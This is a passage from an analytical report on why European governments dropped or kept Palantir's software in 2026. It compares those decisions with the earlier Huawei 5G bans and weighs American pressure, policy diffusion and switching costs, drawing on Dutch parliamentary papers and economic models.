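| Fewest American troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most American troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms imports from the United States | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest share of arms imports from the United States | 7.5% | 18.1% |

American troops were the strongest predictor. The effect of an alliance is less certain. It was significant only at the 10% level, perhaps because the category included strategic partners as well as NATO members. Trade with the United States made no detectable difference. Governments that followed Washington's advice therefore seem to have been thinking more about American military protection than about trade.

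Even a state hosting the most American troops had only about a one-in-four chance of imposing a full ban. The estimates for full bans rest on only six cases. The three countries that host the most American troops, Japan, Germany and South Korea, fell into three different groups.

The coding also measured a country's stance better than it measured the equipment in its networks. Germany was in group 3, but Chinese suppliers provide around 60% of its radio access network, the antennas and related equipment that connect phones to the rest of the network. Rühlig (2025), in *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe revisited*, expects that share to stay about the same until at least 2028.

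### Why a snapshot cannot show one ban causing another

The study records where every state stood on a single day, so it doesn't capture the order in which they acted. Sweden banned Huawei three months after Britain did, but both countries score 4. The models also don't include what other governments had already decided. They can show that governments with stronger military ties to the United States were more hostile to Huawei, but not that Britain's ban made Sweden's more likely.

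The link with troops does not prove coercion either. The United States tends to station troops in countries that fear the same enemies it does, so the host may distrust Chinese equipment without US prompting. Christie and colleagues tried to allow for fear of China by testing each capital's distance from Beijing, which had no effect. But distance is a crude measure of fear, and they tested it in a different model from the one that included troops.

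Some governments changed their positions soon afterwards. A Turkish operator agreed in March 2022 to develop its 5G network with Huawei, and Canada moved to ban the company two months later. To separate American pressure from influence among allies, researchers would need to know when each government came under pressure, when it acted and what its peers had done by then.

### How Japan, Britain and Germany decided

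Krolikowski and Hall (2023), in *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma*, traced step by step how three governments dealt with Huawei. All three relied on the United States for security and on China for trade. Chinese officials, too, made threats, warning Britain and Germany of economic retaliation if they excluded Huawei. Krolikowski and Hall argue that each government responded with a "non-decision decision", reducing Huawei's role without making a single, explicit choice that either power could punish.

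Japan never announced a ban on Huawei. In December 2018 the government said it would consider security risks in its own purchases, and within days it told mobile operators to pay attention to that policy if they wanted radio frequencies. The operators dropped Huawei. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe denied that the government was targeting any company and later told parliament that the policy was not based on an American demand. Of the three countries, only Japan escaped major Chinese pressure over its decision.

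Britain's reversal in 2020 is the clearest example of an American action changing an ally's policy. Early that year, Boris Johnson's government decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of network capacity, outside the most sensitive parts. Pompeo urged Johnson to ban the company entirely, and Trump reportedly did the same by phone, but the decision stood. The United States then restricted Huawei's access to American chip technology. In July, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that the restrictions made Huawei's products less secure and harder to check. The government banned new installations and told operators to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks by 2027.

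Unlike a threat, the American rule made the product itself riskier to use. It also gave Johnson a technical reason for a decision he was under growing political pressure to make. By May, the Conservative rebels and their supporters in Parliament numbered 50, enough to defeat the government. They were angry about Hong Kong, human rights and the pandemic as well as network security. Johnson's chief of staff, Eddie Lister, told a Huawei lobbyist that there was "an American concern and a parliamentary concern". Britain might therefore have banned Huawei without the chip rule, though probably later.

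Germany resisted for longer. Richard Grenell, the American ambassador, threatened to stop sharing intelligence if Germany used Huawei's equipment. Krolikowski and Hall report that German officials took such threats seriously, but Rühlig calls Grenell's threat empty and concludes that American pressure did not determine Germany's course. The mobile operators opposed a ban and had a more immediate threat, to demand compensation for any equipment they had to replace. The Chancellery mostly cited this legal risk when it sided with them.

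In 2021 Germany passed a law that allowed it to exclude a supplier, but only if four parts of the government agreed. In July 2024 it signed contracts requiring the three operators to remove critical Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by 2026, and Chinese technology from the software that manages the radio network by 2029. The government called this a decisive step, but Rühlig considers it largely symbolic. The core was already almost free of Chinese components, and the second stage requires new software but no new antennas. Germany's exit policy therefore still left most of its Chinese equipment in place in late 2026, when the first deadline was due.

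Krolikowski and Hall chose these cases to develop their concept, not to isolate American influence, but the cases show that even close allies did not comply automatically. Japan had already excluded Huawei when Pompeo and Grenell made their threats in 2019. After similar threats, Britain reversed its position and Germany delayed for a long time.

Governments also seem to have watched one another. Australia banned Huawei openly in 2018, and China responded by denouncing the ban and buying fewer Australian goods. Krolikowski and Hall think this may have influenced the other governments' calculations, which would help explain why Japan acted so quietly. In 2019 a senior telecommunications official from northern Europe told Rühlig, "We are all watching Germany," and predicted that the rest of the continent would follow its decision. But Germany took so long that most other EU members acted without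 it.

### The same dependence in reverse

If governments rejected a Chinese supplier because they depend on American protection, they should also be reluctant to drop an American one. The governments that host the most American troops should then be the slowest to leave Palantir.

Some of the decisions fit this view. Poland, which looks to American forces for protection against Russia, bought Palantir's software. Britain, a close intelligence partner of the United States, kept it. France, which has its own nuclear weapons and hardly any American troops, decided to replace it. Germany is the main exception. It hosts the largest American force in Europe, yet its armed forces refused Palantir and its domestic intelligence agency reportedly chose a French product.

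Four countries are too few to test the idea, and other explanations predict the same choices. Poland, for instance, also wanted software that was compatible with NATO's systems and had a record in combat. A case for coercion would need evidence that Washington tried to influence these governments.

### American pressure on Europe

The American government has openly objected to European rules that would disadvantage American technology companies. In a cable dated 18 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered diplomats to lobby against attempts to regulate how those companies handle foreigners' data, according to a Reuters report carried by CP24, *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). According to the cable, such rules could interfere with AI services. The order is stronger evidence of what the American government wants than of coercion, because diplomats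 can argue against a law without threatening anyone.

On 3 June the European Commission proposed favouring European companies in highly sensitive public purchases of cloud computing, AI and other technology. Two days later, Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, warned Europe against "decoupling" from the United States in these fields. 华侨网's *美大使急喊：美国赢中国才重要，欧盟别想着“自主* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on an AFP report, says he argued that America needed to win an AI "war" with China and that Europe could not catch up alone. Puzder admitted that he had not studied the proposals in detail.

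American business groups also linked purchasing to defence. Heiber (2026), in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion*, an article for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that shutting American firms out of sensitive cloud work would undermine the partnership behind transatlantic security. The Chamber represents companies that would lose sales, and it cannot withdraw American protection.

Puzder's language was much harsher in October, when he threatened the EU with "devastating" consequences, as 24 Канал's *Посол США пригрозив ЄС "руйнівними" наслідками* (2026) reported. This is the clearest hard threat of the year, but it concerned radio frequencies. The EU was considering limits on the access of Elon Musk's SpaceX to European spectrum, according to 15min's *FT*, a Lithuanian summary of a Financial Times report.

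In its rules on advanced chips, Washington has also spelled out what it wants from other governments and what they may lose by refusing. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out new controls to stop Chinese companies from training advanced AI models on American chips in foreign data centres. Countries that tolerate evasion of these controls could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the American export control system.

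The same rule may encourage some governments to rely on American cloud companies, whether or not officials intended this. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier than a local one to equip a data centre in Malaysia.

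None of these cases involves a threat to punish a government for dropping Palantir. They meet only part of the standard that Simmons and colleagues set for alleging coercion. The powerful actor and its general preference are clear, but no visible channel connects American pressure to any of the decisions about Palantir. Private threats may exist, and Grenell's threat over Huawei suggests that American officials are willing to make them.

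### The American programme to export AI packages

The United States also offers rewards for adopting its technology. The main scheme began as the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump established by executive order. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (October 2025) reported that the chosen companies would get federal loans, government investment and faster export licences.

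The Commerce Department invited proposals from April to June 2026. Each group of companies had to offer a "full-stack" package, covering everything from chips and data to models, cybersecurity and finished applications. American officials will present the selected packages to buyers abroad, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). When it opened the programme, the International Trade Administration said it wanted the next generation of global AI infrastructure to be built on American technology, standards and values.

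Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By the time the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November, it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Diplomats will show foreign governments a "menu" of packages, Stan reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The chosen groups will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for support for single deals without offering the full stack.

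Buying chips, cloud, models and applications as one integrated, full-stack package could make it harder for a government to leave later. Replacing the model may also mean adapting the applications and security tools that came with it, whereas a government that buys from different suppliers can replace one part and keep the others. How much harder leaving would be depends on whether the parts follow open standards.

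It is less clear that the programme will change any government's mind. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use it for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If a ministry was going to buy American software regardless, support for the seller makes the purchase easier but does not cause it. The programme's first selections also came too late to affect most of the year's decisions about Palantir, and came only eleven days before Poland signed its contract.

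Access to chips is a more valuable reward. In November the United States agreed to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar had been in the full-use group for Huawei in 2021, but that did not prevent the later reward. In August the State Department launched a separate programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

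These offers might persuade a government to buy something American, but they give it little reason to keep a particular platform. A country could take American chips under one of these schemes and still replace Palantir with ChapsVision.

### Why close allies left anyway

Perhaps the simplest reason is that Washington has not made a comparable effort. Senior US officials spent years asking governments for one specific decision on Huawei and named what those governments might lose if they refused. In 2026 officials complained about several European policies at once, and most of the exits involved a single contract at a single agency. Withholding intelligence from Germany because its army had chosen different software would be drastic, and German officials might not believe such a threat after Grenell's empty one.

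Carrying out such a threat would also hurt the United States. Bosticco (2026), in *Why the United States Needs Europe*, points out that Europe is a vast market for American technology and a partner in producing it, and argues that Washington should offer allies a stake in that technology instead of exploiting their dependence. The interest is shared but unequal, because a European army that lost American intelligence in a crisis would suffer much sooner than an American company that lost a European contract.

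Pressure to keep a platform can also backfire. If Washington threatens allies for leaving an American supplier, it confirms that it is willing to use their dependence against them, which is one of the main reasons they want to leave. Its threats over Huawei could not backfire in this way because they concerned another country's supplier.

The two effects can be put in a simple model. Let q be the chance that Washington would use a government's dependence against it in a dispute. Let D be the damage if Washington punished the government for leaving, and L the loss if the government stayed and Washington cut off the platform. Let v be the value of leaving for all other reasons, after subtracting the switching cost. The government leaves if

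v + q × L > q × D

Suppose, with invented figures, that v is −2, so leaving is not worthwhile on other grounds, and that L is 50. If D is 30, the government leaves once q rises above 10%. If D is 60, it stays at any q. Greater threats from Washington therefore push governments to leave if they fear losing the software more than losing American protection, and to stay if they fear losing the protection more. France is probably closer to the first kind and Poland to the second. The model is crude because Washington might be willing to impose one penalty but not the other.

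European debate in the summer of 2026 focused on Washington's power to cut off access to American AI. Days after Washington restricted access to Anthropic's leading models, European AI sovereignty was "the obsession" at the G7 summit and a large technology fair in France, according to *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026). *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (Euronews, 2026), an opinion article published at the end of June, argued that Europe should reduce its dependence because it could be cut off. But the German armed forces had already rejected Palantir in April, so the June restriction cannot explain their decision.

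Many of the exits also gave Washington little to punish. The German interior ministry said it had no particular manufacturer in mind, much as Abe had said about Huawei. The Dutch defence ministry has a target date but still uses Palantir, and both countries remain in a NATO command that runs on the company's software. These could be non-decision decisions of the kind Krolikowski and Hall describe, with the United States now the power that governments are trying not to offend. The ministries could equally be vague because they have not yet found a replacement.

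France is different because its prime minister announced the exit himself. If France completes the exit without visible punishment, other governments will have reason to think that leaving is safer than they feared. Retaliation would make leaving look riskier, or at least lead them to leave more quietly, as Japan may have learned to do from Australia's experience with China.

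## The view that governments react separately to the same events, and how to test it

A sceptic would see the exits as separate reactions to the same events. European governments received the same bad news about American technology at about the same time, and on this view several would have turned away from Palantir in 2026 even if none had known what the others were planning.

Officials in Berlin, Paris and Copenhagen could follow the bad news from the United States as easily as officials in The Hague. In a debate in the Dutch House of Representatives on 20 May 2026, members raised American troop withdrawals from Europe, tariff threats over Greenland and doubts about Washington's commitment to NATO (Tweede Kamer, *Nationale veiligheidsstrategie van de Verenigde Staten*). That spring Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto on social media, and the Dutch government had to answer a parliamentary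 question about whether it conflicted with the government's values. In June the United States restricted foreign access to some leading AI models.

Events like these can produce a cluster on their own. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 governments use a foreign platform and each has a 0.5% chance of deciding to leave in any month. About one will leave in six months. If a shock raises the monthly chance to 5%, about eight will leave in the next six months, even if none pays attention to what the others do.

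The sceptical view can also explain the first exit. Diffusion cannot, because the first government to leave had nobody to follow.

Poland is harder to explain, since the same news reached Warsaw and the government there bought Palantir's software anyway. The sceptic's answer is that governments with different circumstances react differently to the same event. Adam (2015), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, sets out a condition for policy change that makes this precise. It comes from Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously*. A government tries to change policy when

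E(new) × U(new) − E(old) × U(old) > C / p

Here E is how well a policy solves the problem, U is its value to the government in votes and ideology, C is the cost of changing, and p is the chance that an attempted change succeeds. Suppose E × U is 10 for the American platform and 8 for the replacement, C is 2, and p is 50%. The difference is −2 and the threshold is 4, so the government stays. If a dispute with Washington cuts E × U for the American platform to 3, the difference rises to 5 and the government tries to leave. A government whose C is 4 has a threshold of 8, so it stays despite the same dispute.

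Another government's exit could also lead a government to switch, since a successful replacement abroad would raise E(new) and approval from peers would raise U(new). Outsiders see only that the government changed its policy, not why. But the sceptical account can explain any decision if researchers choose the costs and values after the event, so it is informative only if they measure those circumstances beforehand.

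### How independent governments can seem to copy one another

Independent decisions can look like diffusion even without a common shock. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two hypothetical groups of governments. Both groups know where a new policy stands ideologically but not how well it works, and both choose policies in two successive periods. Governments in the first group learn only from their own experience, while those in the second also learn from one another's experiments. The two groups' choices look so similar that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from the first group.

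A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Suppose a replacement for a foreign platform is equally likely to be 4 units better or 4 units worse, and only a trial can show which. Let b be what a government gains in each period from having its own supplier, regardless of quality. b is negative for a government that prefers an American supplier.

Take governments with b between −4 and 4, and suppose that they cannot observe one another. One that tries the replacement gets b on average in the first period. In the second, it keeps the replacement if it is good and otherwise goes back, which is worth (b + 4) / 2 on average. It therefore tries the replacement if

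b + (b + 4) / 2 > 0, or b > −4/3

All the governments above that line try the replacement at once. If it is bad, they all switch back in the second period. An observer would see like-minded governments adopt a policy together and then abandon it soon after it failed for the others, and might well conclude that they had learned from one another's failures.

If the governments can observe one another, those with b below 0 do better to wait, because they can let others run the trial and still get (b + 4) / 2 in the second period. Only governments with b above 0 go first. If the replacement works, all the others with b down to −4 follow, including those between −4 and −4/3 that would never have tried it alone.

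If governments learn from each other, fewer should therefore move first, and a late group of reluctant governments should follow after a success. An anonymous graduate student, whose notes on the paper appear as Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, likewise argues that experimenting is risky, so a government that can watch others has less reason to do it. The student also warns that the paper's proposed tests may be nearly impossible to apply in practice. It is too early to try them on Palantir, since all the exits of 2026 belong to the model's first period.

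Adam examined the problem with a computer simulation of 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid, where most states had eight neighbours. At each of ten steps, every state chose between two policies. All started with the less effective one, and they differed in how much it took to make them change. In one version states relied on their own experience, and in the other they gave more weight to their neighbours' experience.

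The simulation supported the warning that researchers can mistake clusters of similar policies for diffusion. Adam proposes looking for reversals instead. If a government adopts a policy, drops it and perhaps adopts it again while the same parties stay in power, it is more likely to be reacting to what others have found. Adam's examples include Bavaria, where a conservative government introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them.

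An equivalent here would be a government that left Palantir and then returned after seeing its neighbours struggle with European software. The French intelligence agency's apparent reversal would not count if the agency already planned to leave when it renewed its contract, as Palantir's account implies.

### A statistical test

A researcher with a record of which governments left, and when, could estimate the following model:

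log[pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)] = mₜ + b × Xᵢ + r × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × Eⱼ,ₜ₋₁

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that government i decides to leave in month t, given that it has not already done so. Here b has a new meaning, given in the table.

| Term | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| mₜ | Month effect: whatever raises or lowers every government's odds equally in month t | The American access restriction in June |
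| Xᵢ | Government i's own traits | Contract end date, American troops, depth of use |
| b | How strongly those traits matter | Estimated from the data |
| Eⱼ,ₜ₋₁ | 1 if government j had decided to leave by the end of the previous month, otherwise 0 | 1 for France from July 2026 |
| wᵢⱼ | How much weight government i gives to government j | High for allies that share data |
| r | How strongly peers' earlier exits matter | Estimated from the data |

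If governments decide independently, r is zero. Suppose instead that r is 1 and a government's weights add up to 1. If its chance of leaving in a given month is 2% when none of its peers has left, that chance rises to about 5% once all of them have.

The test depends on differences between governments within the same month, so it can work only if they weight each other's exits differently. If every government gives equal weight to every other, all those that have not yet left see the same number of earlier exits in any given month. The last term then has the same value for all of them, just like the month effect, and no amount of data can separate the two. If the Dutch give a lot of weight to Germany and the Spanish give it little, a Dutch exit soon after a German one, with none in Spain, would be evidence of influence.

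Ten exits allow very few such comparisons. The first provides no information about r because no government had left before it, and months without exits provide none either. Suppose that each of the other nine exits comes from a group of about 30 governments, half of which have a close peer that has already left. If peers have no influence, each exit is equally likely to come from either half. At least eight of the nine would have to come from the half with such a peer to meet the usual standard of less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Seven would not be enough, since seven or more would occur by chance 9% of the time.

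Now suppose that influence is real, and that a close peer's exit doubles a government's chance of leaving. Eight or more of the nine exits would then come from the half with such a peer only 14% of the time, so the test would miss this large effect in about six cases out of seven. To detect it four times out of five, a researcher would need more than 50 exits. A real study would need even more, because this example ignores the governments' own traits, and each trait added to the model requires more data.

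The seven exit decisions about Palantir in 2026 are fewer still, and three came from German authorities, which share a press and much of their law. The DeepSeek bans would add cases, but banning an app is too different from replacing an intelligence system to treat both as the same kind of event.

Month effects also remove only the part of a shock that affects every country equally. The dispute over Greenland, for example, presumably worried Denmark more than Spain. If countries that a shock hits hard are also close peers, their exits will look like influence even when each would have left on its own. One check would be to add peers' future exits to the model. A government can seldom follow a decision that a peer has not yet made, so if future exits predict its behaviour as well as past ones do, similarity between the governments probably explains the pattern.

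Contract dates could also provide a test. Governments signed many of their contracts years ago, for reasons unconnected with the disputes of 2026, so some could leave cheaply this year and others could not. A researcher could compare governments whose contracts ended just before a neighbour's exit with those whose contracts ended just after it. This would require a list of contracts, including those that governments renewed without announcing it.

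A clearly positive r would not show how the decisions spread. Gilardi (2010) thought that research had provided strong evidence of diffusion, but evidence that usually could not separate learning, competition and emulation.

### How news coverage distorts the record

Such a list would be hard to compile, even for one country. In *Antwoord van minister Van Weel* (2026), the Dutch justice minister told Parliament that the government had no overview of its current, future and expired contracts with Palantir, because each agency does its own buying. In August 2025, the justice ministry had answered questions about its use of the company's software without mentioning a border-control system, which was then another minister's responsibility. The investigative outlet Follow the Money pointed out the omission in April 2026.

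By then the border police had stopped using the software. Van Weel doesn't say why, but they may have decided to leave Palantir before such departures became news, in which case nobody counted theirs.

Exits can appear to come in a wave if journalists look harder for them after a prominent one. Suppose one agency leaves each month, and the press reports one exit in five before the French announcement and four in five afterwards. The rate of reported exits would quadruple while the real rate stayed the same. Month effects would absorb this increase if coverage grew equally everywhere. But if coverage grew most in France's neighbours, the test would show influence among neighbours where there was none.

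Parliamentary papers have the same bias, because MPs often ask about what they have just read. The Dutch questions about France's decision came a week after an article in the newspaper NRC. On 20 October, Kathmann and Bolhuis (2026) asked in *De afhankelijkheid van Palantir bij Defensie* about a new Follow the Money article on Palantir's hold over European infrastructure. Dassen (2026) asked about the same article a week later in *Het FTM-artikel 'Palantir heeft ‘gevaarlijke’ grip op cruciale Europese infrastructuur'*. A count of MPs' references to Palantir would therefore partly measure press coverage.

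News reports can also give MPs a false idea of what other governments have done. In the May debate, Dassen said that both Germany and the United Kingdom were refusing Palantir, but the British government was keeping its health and defence contracts with the company. So a government could follow an exit that never happened, and a model built on real exits would not capture that influence.

### The Dutch papers that cite other countries

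Unlike a table of dates, documents can sometimes show that a politician knew of a foreign decision and used it as an argument. The Dutch documentary record is unusually full.

| Date | Paper | Foreign decision it refers to | Other grounds or subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Motion to make the government independent of Palantir | Germany's plans to replace the software | Supervisors cannot see the source code |
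| 20 May 2026 | Motion to replace Palantir | The German armed forces' refusal | Armies benefit from shared systems |
| 20 May 2026 | Motion for a European technology fund | None | American strategy; dependence on American platforms |
| 23 June 2026 | Internal defence ministry note | None | Sovereignty; Palantir's dominance of the market |
| 2 July 2026 | Motion to end all use within two years | None | The government's own phase-out; NATO's use of Maven |
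| 1 September 2026 | Government answers to MPs | France's replacement of Palantir, raised by the MP | Sovereignty; continuity |
| 8 October 2026 | Motion for a timeline of at most two years | None | Sovereignty; opportunities for Dutch companies |

In the first motion in the table, Six Dijkstra, Kathmann and colleagues (2025) treated Germany as a model months before the German armed forces ruled out Palantir. They asked the government to demand access to the source code, as they said Germany had done, and to develop alternatives with like-minded countries. According to Van Weel, the House adopted the motion against the government's advice. This is good evidence that Dutch MPs were watching Germany before the manifesto appeared or Washington restricted access to AI models.

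The May motion went further. Dassen argued for moving to European alternatives because the German armed forces had chosen one and because European armies work together better with shared systems. Germany had not yet picked a product, so the Dutch could not learn from its results. The second reason describes a network effect, since Germany's choice makes a European system more useful to the Dutch. The same effect can also favour Palantir, whose software NATO and several allies already use.

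Foreign Minister Berendsen advised the House to reject the motion. That evening Dassen also proposed a fund for European digital infrastructure, and Berendsen left that decision to the House. The motion for the fund cited an American strategy that treats technological dominance as an instrument of power, and a finding by the Dutch Court of Audit that 700 government services run on American companies' platforms. It did not cite another government as an example. Dassen thus used a peer's decision to argue for one proposal and a common shock to argue for the other on the same day. Berendsen's different responses don't show that the government objected to following Germany, since a fund also demands much less than giving up a system in use.

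The government's papers contain little about other countries' exits. Defensie's *Tweesporenbeleid ‘AI-Decision Support Systems’*, an internal note of 23 June, explains the ministry's plan to develop a European system while it continues to use Palantir. It refers to changes in world politics and to the risks of relying on one supplier. It mentions coordination with partner countries but neither the German refusal nor the French announcement of the week before. That favours the view that governments react separately, although the note's main purpose was to get a letter to Parliament approved, and officials had little reason to list every influence on the policy.

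On 1 September the government answered Dassen's questions about France. It said the defence ministry was in contact with France and other countries about a joint plan to develop a European system, according to Rijksoverheid. Such contact gives one government a way to influence another, but the government did not say that France's decision prompted the contact. When asked whether it would replace Palantir in all public bodies under its control, it said the defence ministry and the police were studying alternatives. It declined to set a timetable for reducing overall dependence on American technology, partly because technology changes quickly.

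The October motion, *Motie van het lid Jagtenberg c.s. over een concrete tijdlijn* (Jagtenberg and Struijs, 2026), relied on domestic arguments. It cited the House's earlier call for independence from Palantir and said that Dutch and European companies had the expertise to provide an alternative. If MPs had been following other European governments, October would have been a good time to say so, because the French and German decisions were both public. But they may have chosen domestic arguments because they thought Dutch jobs would win more votes.

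The printed motions of May, July and October show what their movers thought would persuade colleagues. They do not record how the House voted, and the examples they cite may not have changed anyone's mind. Dassen had broader objections to Palantir, including its ties to the CIA and the American military, and would probably have opposed the company without Germany's example. It would be much better evidence of influence if an MP had defended Palantir until Germany refused it.

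The government's replies also do not rule out a purchase. Van Weel said in June that the armed forces were studying how far Palantir's technology could help NATO members work together. In October Dassen asked whether the defence ministry had for some time been running a pilot to examine buying Maven. If it had, the ministry was considering a larger commitment to Palantir while looking for a way to stop using it.

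### What the order of events rules out

A cause must come before its effect, so dates can rule out some explanations even when there are too few cases for statistics. The American access restriction of 12 June, for example, came too late to cause the German armed forces' refusal or the domestic intelligence agency's reported choice. The manifesto is harder to rule out. The BBC was reporting on it by 25 April, three days before Vice Admiral Daum spoke. It could have influenced what he told reporters, but three days is hardly enough time to decide a military procurement.

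The Dutch defence ministry's plan was also too early to be a response to France. Its state secretary promised Parliament more information about the policy on 2 June, ten days before the American restriction and two weeks before the French announcement. Both events may have affected how firmly the ministry pursued the plan, but neither can have prompted it.

Germany's refusal came about five weeks before the Dutch policy. If drafts of the policy exist from before 28 April, the public refusal did not prompt it, but Germany could still have influenced it. Dutch MPs had been citing Germany's intentions since September 2025, and defence officials who meet regularly may have known of them earlier.

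## Why a decision to leave can take years to carry out

An agency can remove a chatbot in days, but a data-analysis platform takes much longer, mostly because of what staff have built on it. On 29 June 2026 Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, sent parliament a plan for replacing Palantir. In the letter, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026), he expected the core of a European system to be working by mid-2028. The ministry would start phasing out the American software only after that.

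### What an agency has to redo

The table breaks the switching cost of a data-analysis platform into six parts. For comparison, the last column covers a much easier change, in which an agency keeps an application but replaces the language model it uses.

| Cost | Replacing a data-analysis platform | Changing the model behind an application |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The agency pays for two systems if the old contract is still running | Usually small if the agency pays by use |
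| Data conversion | Technicians move the records, and also the links and access rules added in the old software | None if the records stay in the agency's own database |
| Rebuilt workflows | Technicians reconnect each database and rewrite searches, alerts and reports | Developers change the connection and adjust the instructions sent to the model |
| Security accreditation | Specialists test and approve the whole system before it handles secret data | Specialists approve the new model and its host |
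| Retraining | Analysts learn a new system | Little, since the application looks the same |
| Lost performance | The new product may do less, and staff work more slowly at first | The new model may be worse at some tasks |

Converting data is harder than copying files. For example, the old software may have linked a suspect to a car even though two databases spell the suspect's name differently. New software with different matching rules may miss that link or create a false one, so investigators have to compare the two systems' results on real cases. The agency has to keep both systems running, and pay for both, until they finish.

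An application, by contrast, sends text to a language model through an interface and gets text back. A developer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code and rerunning the tests. Switching takes more work if the agency's existing cloud doesn't offer the new model, or if the model carries out long tasks on its own, because there is more behaviour to test.

### Cheap at first, expensive later

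Suppliers know that a buyer who has invested in using their product will find it hard to leave, so they compete to win the buyer early. They offer a low price to attract customers and charge a high one after the customers are locked in, which Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. The pattern is clearest when prices are negotiated individually, or when locked-in customers buy extras such as servicing. Large government software contracts often meet both conditions.

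In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly offsets the later overcharge, so the buyer loses nothing over the life of the product. Klemperer thinks buyers usually do worse than this. Most theoretical models imply that switching costs raise suppliers' profits, and limited laboratory evidence supports this, although he found little convincing evidence from real markets.

European governments now worry that Washington could restrict Palantir's exports, and even a fair price over the whole contract would not cover that risk. Palantir can fix its price for ten years without being able to guarantee that Washington will never impose restrictions. Governments that signed before they took this risk seriously probably did not ask for a discount to cover it.

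Switching costs also make it hard for a new supplier to grow by taking customers from an established one. A European company has a better chance of winning a new project, where there is nothing to convert. That may be one reason the German armed forces could refuse Palantir and expect a working alternative within about a year, while the Dutch need two years before they can start removing it.

### Evidence from American mainframes

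American federal agencies faced similar choices in the 1970s when they bought mainframes, the large central computers of the time. In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, Greenstein (1990) reconstructed their purchases from 1972 to 1983 by comparing successive inventories of each office's computers. The statistical analysis used more than 550 purchases by offices that had previously had mainframes from at most one supplier.

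It estimated how likely each of the five largest suppliers was to win a purchase. In the model, each supplier j has a score, uⱼ, that depends on the office's needs and on the equipment it already has. The chance that the office picks supplier j is

P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

Having a system on site raised a supplier's score by more than 2 points, at least for suppliers other than IBM. If an office finds five suppliers equally attractive, each has a 20% chance of being chosen. If one of them already has a system there and its score is 2 points higher, its chance rises to about 65%.

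The size of the existing installation made little difference. One explanation is that most switching costs came from setting up the operating system and training staff, which an office must do whether it has one machine or several. If the same is true of data-analysis platforms, a government with a small Palantir system may find it nearly as hard to leave as one with a large system. But mainframes are very different from these platforms, and a larger platform surely has more connections to rebuild.

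Federal offices were much less loyal to IBM than its private customers, who bought from it again about 90% of the time, compared with 60% to 80% for other suppliers. Many people blamed Congress, where Representative Jack Brooks was said to favour IBM's competitors. Greenstein found another explanation in IBM's own products. Many offices had old machines from its 1400 series, whose programs did not transfer easily to the newer 360 and 370 series. Offices with a 360 or 370 chose IBM about as often as other suppliers' customers stayed with theirs. IBM customers without one chose it at nearly the same rate as offices that had never had an IBM system.

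An office has less reason to stay with its supplier if it will have to convert its programs either way. A government could therefore time its exit for when the supplier replaces its product with an incompatible one.

Repeat purchases alone do not prove lock-in, because an office may return to a supplier whose computers it likes. Greenstein accepts that the data cannot fully separate lock-in from satisfaction. But the difference between IBM's product lines is harder to explain by satisfaction alone, and the published article, Greenstein (1993), also reports that compatibility influenced the choice of supplier.

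Agencies also disagreed with their overseers about whether to count conversion costs when comparing bids. Suppose the existing supplier and a rival could each provide a system for 100, and converting the agency's programs to the rival's system would cost the agency 20. If the agency adds the 20 to the rival's bid, the existing supplier can charge almost 120 and still win. If the agency ignores it, the existing supplier has to bid close to 100, but the government may spend 20 on conversion to get a slightly lower bid. Cabral and Greenstein (1990) analysed this trade-off in *Switching Costs and Bidding Parity in Government Procurement of Computer Systems* and found the arguments for counting conversion costs insufficient. European governments face the same choice whenever Palantir bids to replace or extend its own system.

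### How rarely customers change cloud

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year, according to the *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft and Amazon each have 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area. Large customers often use more than one provider but still spend most of their money with one.

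The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found commercial and technical obstacles to switching cloud providers. Providers charge egress fees for moving data to another cloud, which hurt customers with a lot of stored data the most. Their services also have different features and interfaces, so customers who switch have to adapt their programs, and their staff may lack the skills for the new cloud. Discounts for customers who commit to a certain level of spending were less of a problem, because rivals could profitably match them.

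As with mainframes, some customers presumably stay because they are satisfied. The 1% figure also covers all customers, most of whom do not particularly fear being cut off. It is therefore a poor forecast of what a worried intelligence agency will do, but it does suggest that ordinary dissatisfaction rarely makes customers leave.

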